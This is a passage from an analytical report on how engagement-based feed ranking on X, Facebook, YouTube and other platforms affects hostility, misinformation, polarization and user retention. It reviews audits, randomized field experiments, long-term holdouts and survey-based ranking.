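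The change he describes also works indirectly, by raising the scores of friends' posts. If the reply weight of 5 is multiplied by 15 for friends, a friend's calm post with a 0.5 percent chance of a reply earns 0.375 for replies, while a stranger's angering post still earns 0.15. The stranger's post ranks lower even though its score hasn't changed. But if a friend writes the angering post, it earns 2.25. Ragebait from strangers could therefore become rare while quarrels among acquaintances became more prominent. The size of the boost is also uncertain. Mick gives a weight of 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, which is four times the ordinary weight of 5, not 15 times. X may have lowered the boost since July, or Bier may have been describing it differently.

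### Are replies a sign of thought?

Li and Gao offer a different explanation of why reactive content spreads on X. They class likes and retweets as fast because they take one click, and replies and quote-tweets as slow because people have to write something. They think the problem is adding the two together, since enough predicted likes can then make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights are. They propose a gate that multiplies the total by a number between 0 and 1 that falls when predicted slow engagement is below a threshold.

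To test this in a simulation, they built a much smaller version of Twitter's 2023 ranker, with 18 inputs and four predictions, and trained it on the election tweets. They then compared 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility websites with 2,500 linking to mainstream news outlets. The gate lowered the exposure of the low-credibility tweets relative to the mainstream ones. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74 percent shifted exposure toward low-credibility tweets, and even a score that ignored likes and retweets achieved only 7 percent of the gate's effect. X's new weights of August 2026 made no significant difference.

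On X itself, the average low-credibility tweet got only a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility one, so the data don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that misinformation was winning. Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap, but in these data it pushes low-credibility tweets, which were already behind, further back. The more limited finding is that low-credibility tweets depend more on quick reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility tweets, compared with 46 percent on high-credibility tweets.

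Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful, which is hard to reconcile with Bier's account. In the example above, the angering post is six times as likely as the calm one to get a reply, so a gate that demands replies would favor it. Li and Gao also checked 851 tweets with a Community Note, a fact-check written by X's users, and 805 of them had a note rating them misleading. The tweets with notes depended less on likes and retweets than similar tweets without one, so the gate would demote these mostly misleading tweets slightly less. One plausible reason is that people reply to misleading posts to dispute them. Angry or disgusted language was only slightly associated with retweets over replies, much less than a low-credibility link was.

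The simulation also leaves out the "not interested" prediction, which determines the order of the two posts in the example once the reply weight falls to 5. This limits what we can infer from it about X's new weights.

Readers might not notice the gate's effect, even on low-credibility sources. With the threshold at 2, near the strictest setting Li and Gao report, these sources lost about 8 percent of their share of exposure, and the top tenth of tweets stayed the same. Twitter's ranker chose from roughly 1,500 candidate tweets at a time, and most people read only the first few dozen.

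## Randomized field experiments on users' feeds

To find out how ranking affects people, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. Audits can't show these effects because they only measure what ranking adds to a feed. Some researchers have worked with the platforms, while others pay volunteers to install a browser extension that hides or reorders posts before they appear on the screen.

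### Switching ranking off

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known of these experiments on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both. They gave some consenting users a reverse-chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

The chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, so ranking does hold people's attention. It also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it showed them fewer uncivil posts. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have increased incivility while reducing misinformation, possibly because its quality signals detected unreliable sources better than insults. The experiment can't confirm this because it replaced the whole ranking.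 Only about 3 percent of what people saw on the ranked Facebook feed was uncivil, so the absolute difference was small.

None of this measurably changed people's political attitudes. Guess and colleagues paid particular attention to *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They estimated an effect close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations.

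The finding about untrustworthy sources led to a dispute. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud after the presidential election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The comparison group therefore saw a stricter ranked feed than usual, and readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation.

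In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share on Facebook dropped by about 24 percent after the election. If the emergency changes caused all of this drop and it applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78 percent of the chronological feed's. By this rough estimate, ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the gap would have been about 22 percent instead of 41.

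Only 50 of the 90 days came after the election, which suggests that the emergency changes explain less of the gap than this. But false claims may have surged at the same time, in which case the 24 percent understates the effect of the changes. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently. The emergency changes probably account for a good part of the result but not for its direction. They also show how much a company can influence an experiment by changing its feed partway through. Bagchi and colleagues add that some Facebook employees said the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

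*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced personalized ranking with randomly selected posts. This is a larger change than switching to a chronological feed, which still reflects whom people follow. The paper gives results for active users who read posts in Hindi. Over a month, these users spent 35 percent less time on the platform, viewed 14 percent fewer posts, and shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts.

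The averages combine opposite effects on different users. People who had previously engaged with a lot of toxic material saw less of it under random selection, and the most interested users shared 34 percent fewer toxic posts. Among the people with the lowest previous exposure, those with ranking saw about 10 toxic posts and those without it saw about 13. Personalized ranking had shown more toxic posts to the people who responded to them and fewer to the rest. This fits the prediction that a personalized feed can exploit a bias that the average user lacks, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that the feed gave each person what they liked.

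### Removing hostile posts

Switching ranking off changes almost everything about a feed at once, so to find out whether hostility itself keeps people on a site, researchers have to remove hostile posts and leave the rest alone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues did this for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, using an extension that hid toxic posts from about half of its users, chosen at random (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2022). The experiment had 742 participants, according to a ProMarket article by one of the researchers (*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

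In a later version of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that people who saw fewer toxic posts spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer ads, and made their own posts less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, which would explain why people keep reading posts they find unpleasant. This is close to what the exploitation version of the claim requires.

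Tom Cunningham, who led the report on non-engagement signals discussed earlier, doubted an early version of these results, in which hiding roughly 7 percent of posts on Facebook reduced the amount of content people consumed there by 20 percent. That would mean that for every 7 posts the extension hid, people skipped another 13 of their own accord, an effect Cunningham found implausibly large. He also noted that the effect showed up only weakly when plotted over time, and he was not convinced that the researchers had ruled out differences in who dropped out of the two groups. If people who disliked the thinner feed uninstalled the extension at a different rate, the users remaining in each group would no longer be comparable. The direction of the effect is more believable than the size first reported.

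*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a contrary result from two randomized trials with 200,000 users on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. In the second trial, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as people wrote them and kept offensive ones out of the newsfeed, which cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. People also kept writing offensive posts at about the same rate, whereas users of the toxicity extension had become less toxic.

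Nextdoor's trials were far larger, so they deserve more weight in judging whether platforms in general depend on hostility. But people probably open Nextdoor to find a plumber or a lost cat, whether or not there are quarrels, while someone who opens Twitter during an election may have come for the quarrels. Both results can be right, and a company that wants to retain users would then have a reason to keep hostile posts on a site like Twitter but not on one like Nextdoor.

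### Feelings toward the other party

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested how hostile posts affect people's attitudes, with 1,256 X users recruited during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts in the ranked feed that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. The experiment did not require X's cooperation.

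Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their ratings rose by about two points when they were shown fewer hostile posts and fell by about two points when they were shown more. These opposite effects are good evidence that the posts themselves caused the changes, since a general reaction to having one's feed altered would have moved both groups in the same direction. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so two points equals more than three years of change. These results don't show whether the effect lasts beyond the ten days of the experiment.

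A much longer experiment tested whether other changes to ranking have similar effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Each participant kept either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
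- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradict the usual image of Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

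Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points. The result was one of about ten main outcomes and was barely statistically significant, so it is likely to overstate the true effect. It is more credible because Stray and colleagues had committed in advance to pooling the five alternatives, and all five estimates were in the same direction.

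The experiment is only limited evidence that hostile posts were responsible. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, while promoting them and demoting hostile ones reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations without removing hostile posts.

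People used Facebook for 0.37 minutes a day less and Reddit for 0.2 minutes less, but used X for 0.32 minutes more. Four of the five alternative rankings appeared to increase time on X, whereas almost any outside change should have reduced it if X's own ranking had maximized time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume a platform has struck the best balance between profit and social benefit. Real feeds may be worse at maximizing attention than their critics suppose, and X might have been able to reduce hostility without reducing the time people spent on the site.

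The survey of users' experiences fits poorly with the exploitation version of the claim. If ordinary ranking shows people hostile posts against their wishes, demoting those posts should make the feed more pleasant. The alternative that demoted them had no significant effect on reported experiences, and two others (Add News and Challenging Stereotypes) made experiences worse, by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. Those two replaced or diluted posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, so users may have missed those posts. The survey may also have been too insensitive to detect a small improvement, since the extension changed only desktop feeds and most people scroll mainly on their phones.

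### Switching ranking on

Experiments that switch ranking off usually study people who have had ranked feeds for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied switching ranking on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of these users had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could compare those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed.

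| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological before: stayed | Chronological before: switched to ranked | Ranked before: stayed | Ranked before: switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 77% | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
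| Follows a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching ranking on moved an overall index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had almost no effect on the index. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

The asymmetry probably arose because people kept following the accounts they had found through ranking. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, so the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns ranking off still sees posts from those accounts. The chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues gave people on Facebook and Instagram could have preserved earlier effects of ranking in the same way,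 which would help explain why attitudes there didn't change.

The two groups may also have reacted differently because their members had different traits. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. The asymmetry remained after reweighting the data to correct for this, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

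The experiment found a political slant, which is different from a slant toward hostility. Political activists accounted for 27 percent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 22 percent in the chronological one, but the share from entertainment accounts was also higher, at 52 percent compared with 42 percent. News outlets' share was lower in the ranked feed, at 11 percent compared with 27 percent, which matches the disappearance of Reuters and the New York Times in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

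The data also provide some evidence against the suspicion that X's heavy weight on replies fills the feed with arguments. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed therefore had 5.5 comments per 100 likes, and the chronological feed had 5.2. If the reply weight strongly favored posts that start arguments, the difference should have been noticeably larger. However, these totals count everyone's reactions, so the suspicion could still be right about individual users.

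### Why beliefs change less than feeds

Changing a feed's rules immediately changes its contents, and researchers can measure the change precisely from logs of posts. The direction depends on the platform, as chronological order increased political content on Facebook but reduced it on X. These changes are large enough for experiments to detect easily, unlike changes in belief.

The two tasks require very different sample sizes. An experiment with two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations if each group contains about 15.7 / *d*² people. Milli and colleagues found that ranking raised the anger in users' feeds by 0.47 standard deviations, an effect that could be detected with about 140 people in total. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 35,000. Asking people the same questions before the experiment can cut that number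 by more than half, but few experiments are large enough even then.

The null result from Guess and colleagues' Meta experiment doesn't contradict the positive result from Stray and colleagues, because the Meta experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations, and Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027. The Meta experiment showed only that removing ranking for a few months doesn't polarize or depolarize people by much, though headlines reported it as showing that algorithms don't polarize people.

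There are good reasons to expect small effects on beliefs. Hostile posts are a minor part of most feeds, so hiding them leaves most of what people see unchanged. In an early draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues classified 6.6 percent of what their participants saw as toxic. People also form their political views from television, relatives and years of experience. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes an experiment that cut exposure to such sources in people's feeds by about 70 percent for several months and found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among the people who had seen the most of them.

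The results also depend on which questions researchers ask. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about a war and a set of criminal investigations that were in the news at the time, but none on party loyalty. People have usually held their party loyalties for decades, so seven weeks of different posts may be enough to change their opinion of a foreign president but not their loyalty to a party.

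### What these experiments hold fixed

All these experiments change what some people see, while the people who write the posts carry on as before. If one of a columnist's 10,000 followers joins an experiment that demotes insults, the columnist loses almost nothing by being insulting. If X demoted insults for everyone, the columnist might lose half the audience and have a reason to change tone. Comparing two groups of readers can't detect that response, and company holdouts miss it for the same reason. Even the chronological group on Facebook was reading posts that people had written for a ranked feed.

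Stray and colleagues expect their changes to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less polarized users would share less hostile material and creators would adjust to the new ranking. That is plausible, but creators could also adjust by finding hostile phrasing that the classifiers don't recognize. Similarly, a chronological feed for everyone would give users a reason to post more often.

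## Long-term experiments inside platforms

A common objection is that a company that wants to keep its users will have to stop exploiting them, because people hooked by material they regret will tire of the feed and leave. Users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues do quit once the content's pull becomes too strong. Testing the objection on real people means following the same users for months or years, which few researchers outside the platforms can do.

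Even if exploited users leave, the company won't correct the feed unless it notices why they left. Whether it notices depends on how it tests changes.

### Why a two-week test can mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less. The participants agreed that companies care about results over a quarter or a year but can't run every test that long, so they run short tests and extrapolate.

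Short tests are risky for measuring retention because habits change slowly. Participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap halves every month, a one-week test captures 15 percent of the effect, a two-week test 28 percent, and a three-month test 88 percent. Clicks respond at once, so if a change raises clicks but slowly drives people away, a two-week test could show the full increase in clicks but only about a quarter of the eventual loss of users.

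Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, since people who don't open the app during the test can't react to it. Light users may react differently and later. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied how many ads LinkedIn members saw. They found that daily visitors settled into new habits quickly, while people who rarely visited were still adjusting after three months.

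Companies try to get around this by finding a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one, but teams can then game the measure. A participant in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a company that learns from past experiments that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

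A short test can get the direction of the effect wrong even when it measures retention itself. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows how with a model in which new users join in every period and some existing users leave for good:

chance of leaving = (1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the quality of a user's recommendations and e is the user's own loyalty, which the platform can't observe. The platform serves one group of users well (q = 0.75) and another badly (q = 0.25). In Ma's main example, equal numbers of people join each group, and half the newcomers in each are loyal (e = 0.75) and half are fickle (e = 0.25). A new algorithm then raises quality for the badly served group by 75 percent and lowers it for the well-served group by about 6 percent. Working through the equations gives these results, with the population measured in multiples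 of the number of people who join per period:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| User population | 7.11 | 7.14 | 6.86 |

In a one-period test, the new algorithm improves recommendations and reduces departures, but the platform eventually ends up with 3.5 percent fewer users. The well-served group starts as three quarters of the population because its members have accumulated over many periods. Under the new algorithm, the badly served group grows quickly and then levels off, while the larger group keeps shrinking. The total number of users rises for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh.

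Clickbait that pleases occasional visitors and slightly annoys regular ones could have this effect, though Ma doesn't model clickbait and has no data from a real platform. The conditions for a reversal are also fairly strict. The badly served group's percentage gain must be more than nine times the other group's percentage loss. The mechanism doesn't apply where users have no real alternative to the platform, and real platforms may change too often to reach the long run. Ma leaves open whether a developer could postpone the decline forever by adding one harmful boost after another.

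### Reversals on real platforms

The best evidence for the reply comes from a Facebook experiment known internally as the "minimal integrity holdout". Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts for a random group of users than for everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest effects came from switching off the signals against clickbait and sites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

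Facebook had to run the experiment for longer than a month to learn that its clickbait filter wasn't losing users' attention. The one-month result alone would have suggested that it was. The public evidence for the later result is thin. The one-month figure comes from a leaked document and the two-year finding from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the drop was. Facebook may also have kept improving its quality signals during those two years. If so, the group was missing more and more of them, and the two results reflect different treatments.

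YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that kept the old ranking. This account comes from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book, so outsiders can't check it. YouTube's earlier switch to watch time had followed a similar course.

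Notifications can also gain attention while annoying users. Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it expected them to find most relevant, and their use of Facebook fell. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so it continued the experiment for a year. Use slowly recovered and ended up higher than in the comparison group, according to a company post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), an entry on a personal blog. Instagram also reduced its notifications. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram stopped choosing them by the chance of a click and began choosing them by how much difference each would make to the user's activity. A click is weak evidence of such a difference, because people often click on a notification when they would have opened the app anyway. After the change, Instagram sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in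 engagement.

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2016) describes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. At first, these users put more effort into rewording their queries, which a careless analyst might count as higher engagement. Over time they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Search is a favorable case for the reply, because people who search usually know what they are looking for, can tell when they haven't found it, and can switch to a rival in seconds. People scrolling through a feed have no comparable way to tell that it could have been better.

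Some tricks to get attention can still work after a year. Pinterest tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon, in an experiment that lasted more than a year. The badges raised the number of daily active users by 7 percent at first. The effect shrank to 2.5 percent but was still positive at the end. Users evidently got used to the badges without being annoyed enough to leave.

### How common are reversals?

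Most participants in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues did not regard reversals as a widespread problem. They agreed that the public literature probably overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story than an effect that stays the same. They named three areas where reversals are more likely: content quality or relevance, aggressive attempts to make money from online game players, and some experiments on prices.

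The published figures support them. Netflix researchers compared the results of 200 experiments after two weeks and after two months and found that the company would have made the same decision at both points in 95 percent of cases. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find a single experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. (The Bing experiment doesn't contradict this if the early rise was in effort per search and the later fall was in visits, since those are different measures.)

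Netflix's figure offers only limited reassurance about slow harms. Facebook's notification experiment took a year to show a gain, so a comparison at two months might have missed it. Two tests can also agree because neither found anything worth acting on, so the overall rate of agreement could be high even if the tests that did find something often disagreed. If the same 5 percent rate of disagreement applied at a company that runs 10,000 tests a year, 500 decisions a year would be different.

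Companies' long-running experiments are also not a random sample. Teams stop a test early if the results are very bad, and they usually reserve long holdouts for their most important features. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Fifteen of the paper's 25 authors list a company as their affiliation, most of them platforms such as Meta, Netflix, Google and Pinterest. They know about unpublished experiments that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in concluding that their employers' usual tests work.

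The rarity of reversals counts against the reply. If changes that raise engagement over two weeks usually still raise it a year later, users don't usually respond to a platform capturing their attention by using it less. Most of the changes behind these statistics may be harmless improvements that people like, so the rarity of reversals doesn't show that exploitation raises engagement in the long run. But anyone who expects exploitation to drive users away has to explain why it belongs among the exceptions. For clickbait, the exception for content quality is a good explanation.

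### Years without ranking

Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the platforms found that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back than users with engagement-based ranking, and the gap didn't close. If engagement-based ranking drove people away overall, users without it should instead have become more active over time than users with it.

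The best-documented experiment is Twitter's, which began when the company introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes its design. The experiment included 5 percent of all accounts worldwide, and a fifth of those stayed on a timeline that showed tweets and retweets from followed accounts, newest first. This group would have included nearly two million daily users in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper, report that it saw about 38 percent fewer tweets per day than users with the ranked feed.

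Facebook's experiments suggest that the effect takes time to build. In 2018 a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3 percent after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues found an average reduction of about 20 percent over three months. The feeds weren't identical, which may explain some of the difference.

Ranking also changes how much hostile material people see in total. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found a slightly lower rate of insults and other abuse that didn't break Twitter's rules in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. But users of the ranked timeline saw so many more tweets that they encountered more abuse overall. Cunningham and colleagues put the rate at about 8 percent higher in the chronological feed. Because users of that feed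 also saw 38 percent fewer tweets, they saw about a third less abuse in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). An auditor who compared only the rates would wrongly conclude that ranking reduced people's exposure to abuse.

The holdouts refute the simplest version of the reply, that ranking by engagement eventually drives away a platform's audience. They don't show that the exploitative part of ranking keeps people, because they compare the whole production system, including its quality signals, with a feed that has little ranking. People might stay because ranking is useful, for example in finding a friend's wedding photos among 200 other posts, and put up with the exploitative part.

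Staying on a platform also doesn't prove that users are better off. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. These results show no sign of serious harm to the average user, but such surveys rarely detect small effects and may miss large effects on a few vulnerable people.

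### How much will users put up with?

Advertising is a simpler way to test whether people leave when a platform gets worse. Most users presumably prefer fewer ads, and the company can vary the number without changing anything else.

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For one group, the extension hid almost all ads, cutting the number they saw by 82 percent. That group spent only 6 percent more time on Facebook over six weeks, and the response stayed small when the researchers extended the experiment to nineteen weeks. A nine-year experiment inside Facebook found similar sensitivity to ads, with 10 percent more ads reducing time spent by about 1 percent.

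Time spent isn't the same as benefit, so the nine-year experiment also measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared this amount for users with and without ads, 53,083 people in all, and found no significant difference. Four of the seven authors work at Meta. If the result is right, people stay partly because ads do them little harm, so their staying doesn't show that they would tolerate anything.

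Users of the music service Pandora reacted more strongly and more slowly. In a 21-month experiment, the effects of a change in advertising could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. An ad that interrupts a song is harder to ignore than one in a feed. Google found that users adjusted differently, by learning to overlook ads instead of leaving. At LinkedIn, Yan and colleagues found that the effects that developed over three months were much smaller than the immediate ones, though most were still growing.

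The quality of ads may matter more than the number. In a second group, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. In the long run, these users spent 13 percent less time on Facebook and read 13 percent less. That is a larger change than hiding most of the ads produced, and it fits the Facebook and Bing experiments, where people drifted away from material that wasn't worth their time.

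### Clickbait drives people away, but hostility may not

Tom Cunningham, an economist who helped write both workshop reports, distinguishes low-quality content from sensitive content, and this distinction explains much of the evidence. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, gets attention by promising more than it delivers, and after enough disappointments people visit less. Sensitive content, such as a thread in which two politicians insult each other, often delivers what it promises. According to Cunningham, such content often raises both engagement and retention, and platforms that rank it lower often lose some retention.

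The bell-curve model from earlier in the report can show what this does to a feed. Suppose that posts vary in how much engagement they get and in how much they make users come back, and that the correlation between the two is 0.5. Clickbait and hostility each have a correlation of 0.4 with engagement, but they differ in their correlation with retention. One feed ranks by engagement alone. Another ranks by the best prediction of retention that it can make from a post's engagement and its level of clickbait or hostility. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns give the average level in the top 1 percent of posts, in standard deviations above the average post:

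| Property | Correlation with retention | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by predicted retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | −0.1 | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Hostility that retains users slightly | 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Hostility that retains users moderately | 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Hostility that retains users strongly | 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.56 |

Aiming for retention turns a feed full of clickbait into one with less clickbait than the pool of posts it draws on. But it leaves a feed hostile if hostility makes users even slightly more likely to return. It still reduces hostility if engagement overstates how well hostile posts retain users, which here means that the correlation between hostility and retention is below 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). Above 0.2, a company that gives up short-term clicks for long-term retention makes its feed more hostile.

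It is hard to say which row describes real platforms, because Cunningham's claim rests largely on experiments that the companies haven't published. The field experiments discussed earlier give it mixed support. The toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues fits the claim, but was too short to show whether people were still using the sites years later. Neither Nextdoor's filter nor the alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues had much, if any, effect on use. None of these experiments produced the large increase in use that one would expect if hostility were driving many people away.

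The reversals can't fill this gap. Facebook's two-year holdout removed several quality signals at once, and the ones with the largest effects dealt with clickbait and ad-filled sites. The notification and search experiments didn't involve hostility. YouTube's "tabloid-style" videos come closest, since tabloids use scandal and fear as well as exaggeration, but the published account doesn't show which of these viewers were better off without. Many posts also belong to both categories. For example, a false story about a crime by immigrants may disappoint readers who learn that it is false but keep the others coming back.

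The reply therefore works best against exploitation that users come to recognize as a waste of their time. It gives much less reason to expect a platform to correct hostility or fear. Companies do demote hostile material, but Cunningham and colleagues list motives other than retention for using quality signals, such as pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and the companies' own ethical views. These motives can weaken when advertisers or governments change their priorities, even if users' behavior stays the same.

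Competition may make the problem worse. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on three platforms, people spent more of their time on other social media that the extension didn't filter. Some of them may just have wanted more to read. But if they also missed the hostility, a platform that removes it will lose users to rivals that don't.

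## Ranking by satisfaction instead of engagement

If hostile posts keep people coming back, a company that aims for retention has little commercial reason to remove them. It could instead ask people what they think of individual posts and rank by their answers. This might correct the fault more directly, because people can click on a post and still say they didn't want to see it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys.

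### Turning answers into a ranking

The platform shows a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" after a small random sample of posts. A small fraction of users often accounts for most clicks and comments, so random sampling gives everyone else more influence. The platform then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the post, the user and the user's behavior, and adds the prediction to the value function alongside the predicted likes and replies. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop report, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that predicting how users would answer without asking them takes the same technology as predicting whether they will click.

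A simple example shows how this could remove a bias toward threat. Suppose that posts again differ in value (V) and threat (T), and that people respond to them like this:

likes = V + 0.2T

replies = 0.4V + T

A feed that adds likes and replies together ranks posts by 1.4V + 1.2T, so threat (T) counts for almost as much as value (V). If survey answers depend only on V, a model trained to predict them from likes and replies will give replies a negative weight, because likes minus 0.2 × replies equals 0.92V, which contains no threat. The model doesn't need a classifier for threatening posts. The weights can separate value from threat only because likes and replies mix them in different proportions.

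Real predictions are much less accurate. Most users never answer a survey about most kinds of post, so the model has to extrapolate from sparse data. One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. In the bell-curve model, the top 1 percent of posts by predicted answer would average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on actual answers, compared with 2.67 if the predictions were perfect. Some of the error is unavoidable, since a person might rate the same video differently on a bad day. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied with the type of content, for example between posts about cats and posts about politics. A model could therefore be accurate overall but inaccurate on the posts that matter most here.

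Weak predictions also tend to have little influence on the ranking. Well-calibrated predictions that have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. Unless the company gives these predictions a large weight, engagement will still decide the order of most posts.

These difficulties help explain why surveys are less common than the workshop might suggest. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, describes the use of surveys in ranking as far from pervasive. Companies worry that answers will be inconsistent and that interruptions will annoy people, and they often use surveys only to gauge users' general mood.

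### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube has changed its objective twice in search of a better measure of what viewers want. To explain the first change, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights but keeps clicking on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counted in the video's favor, even though the video disappointed the fan. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent.

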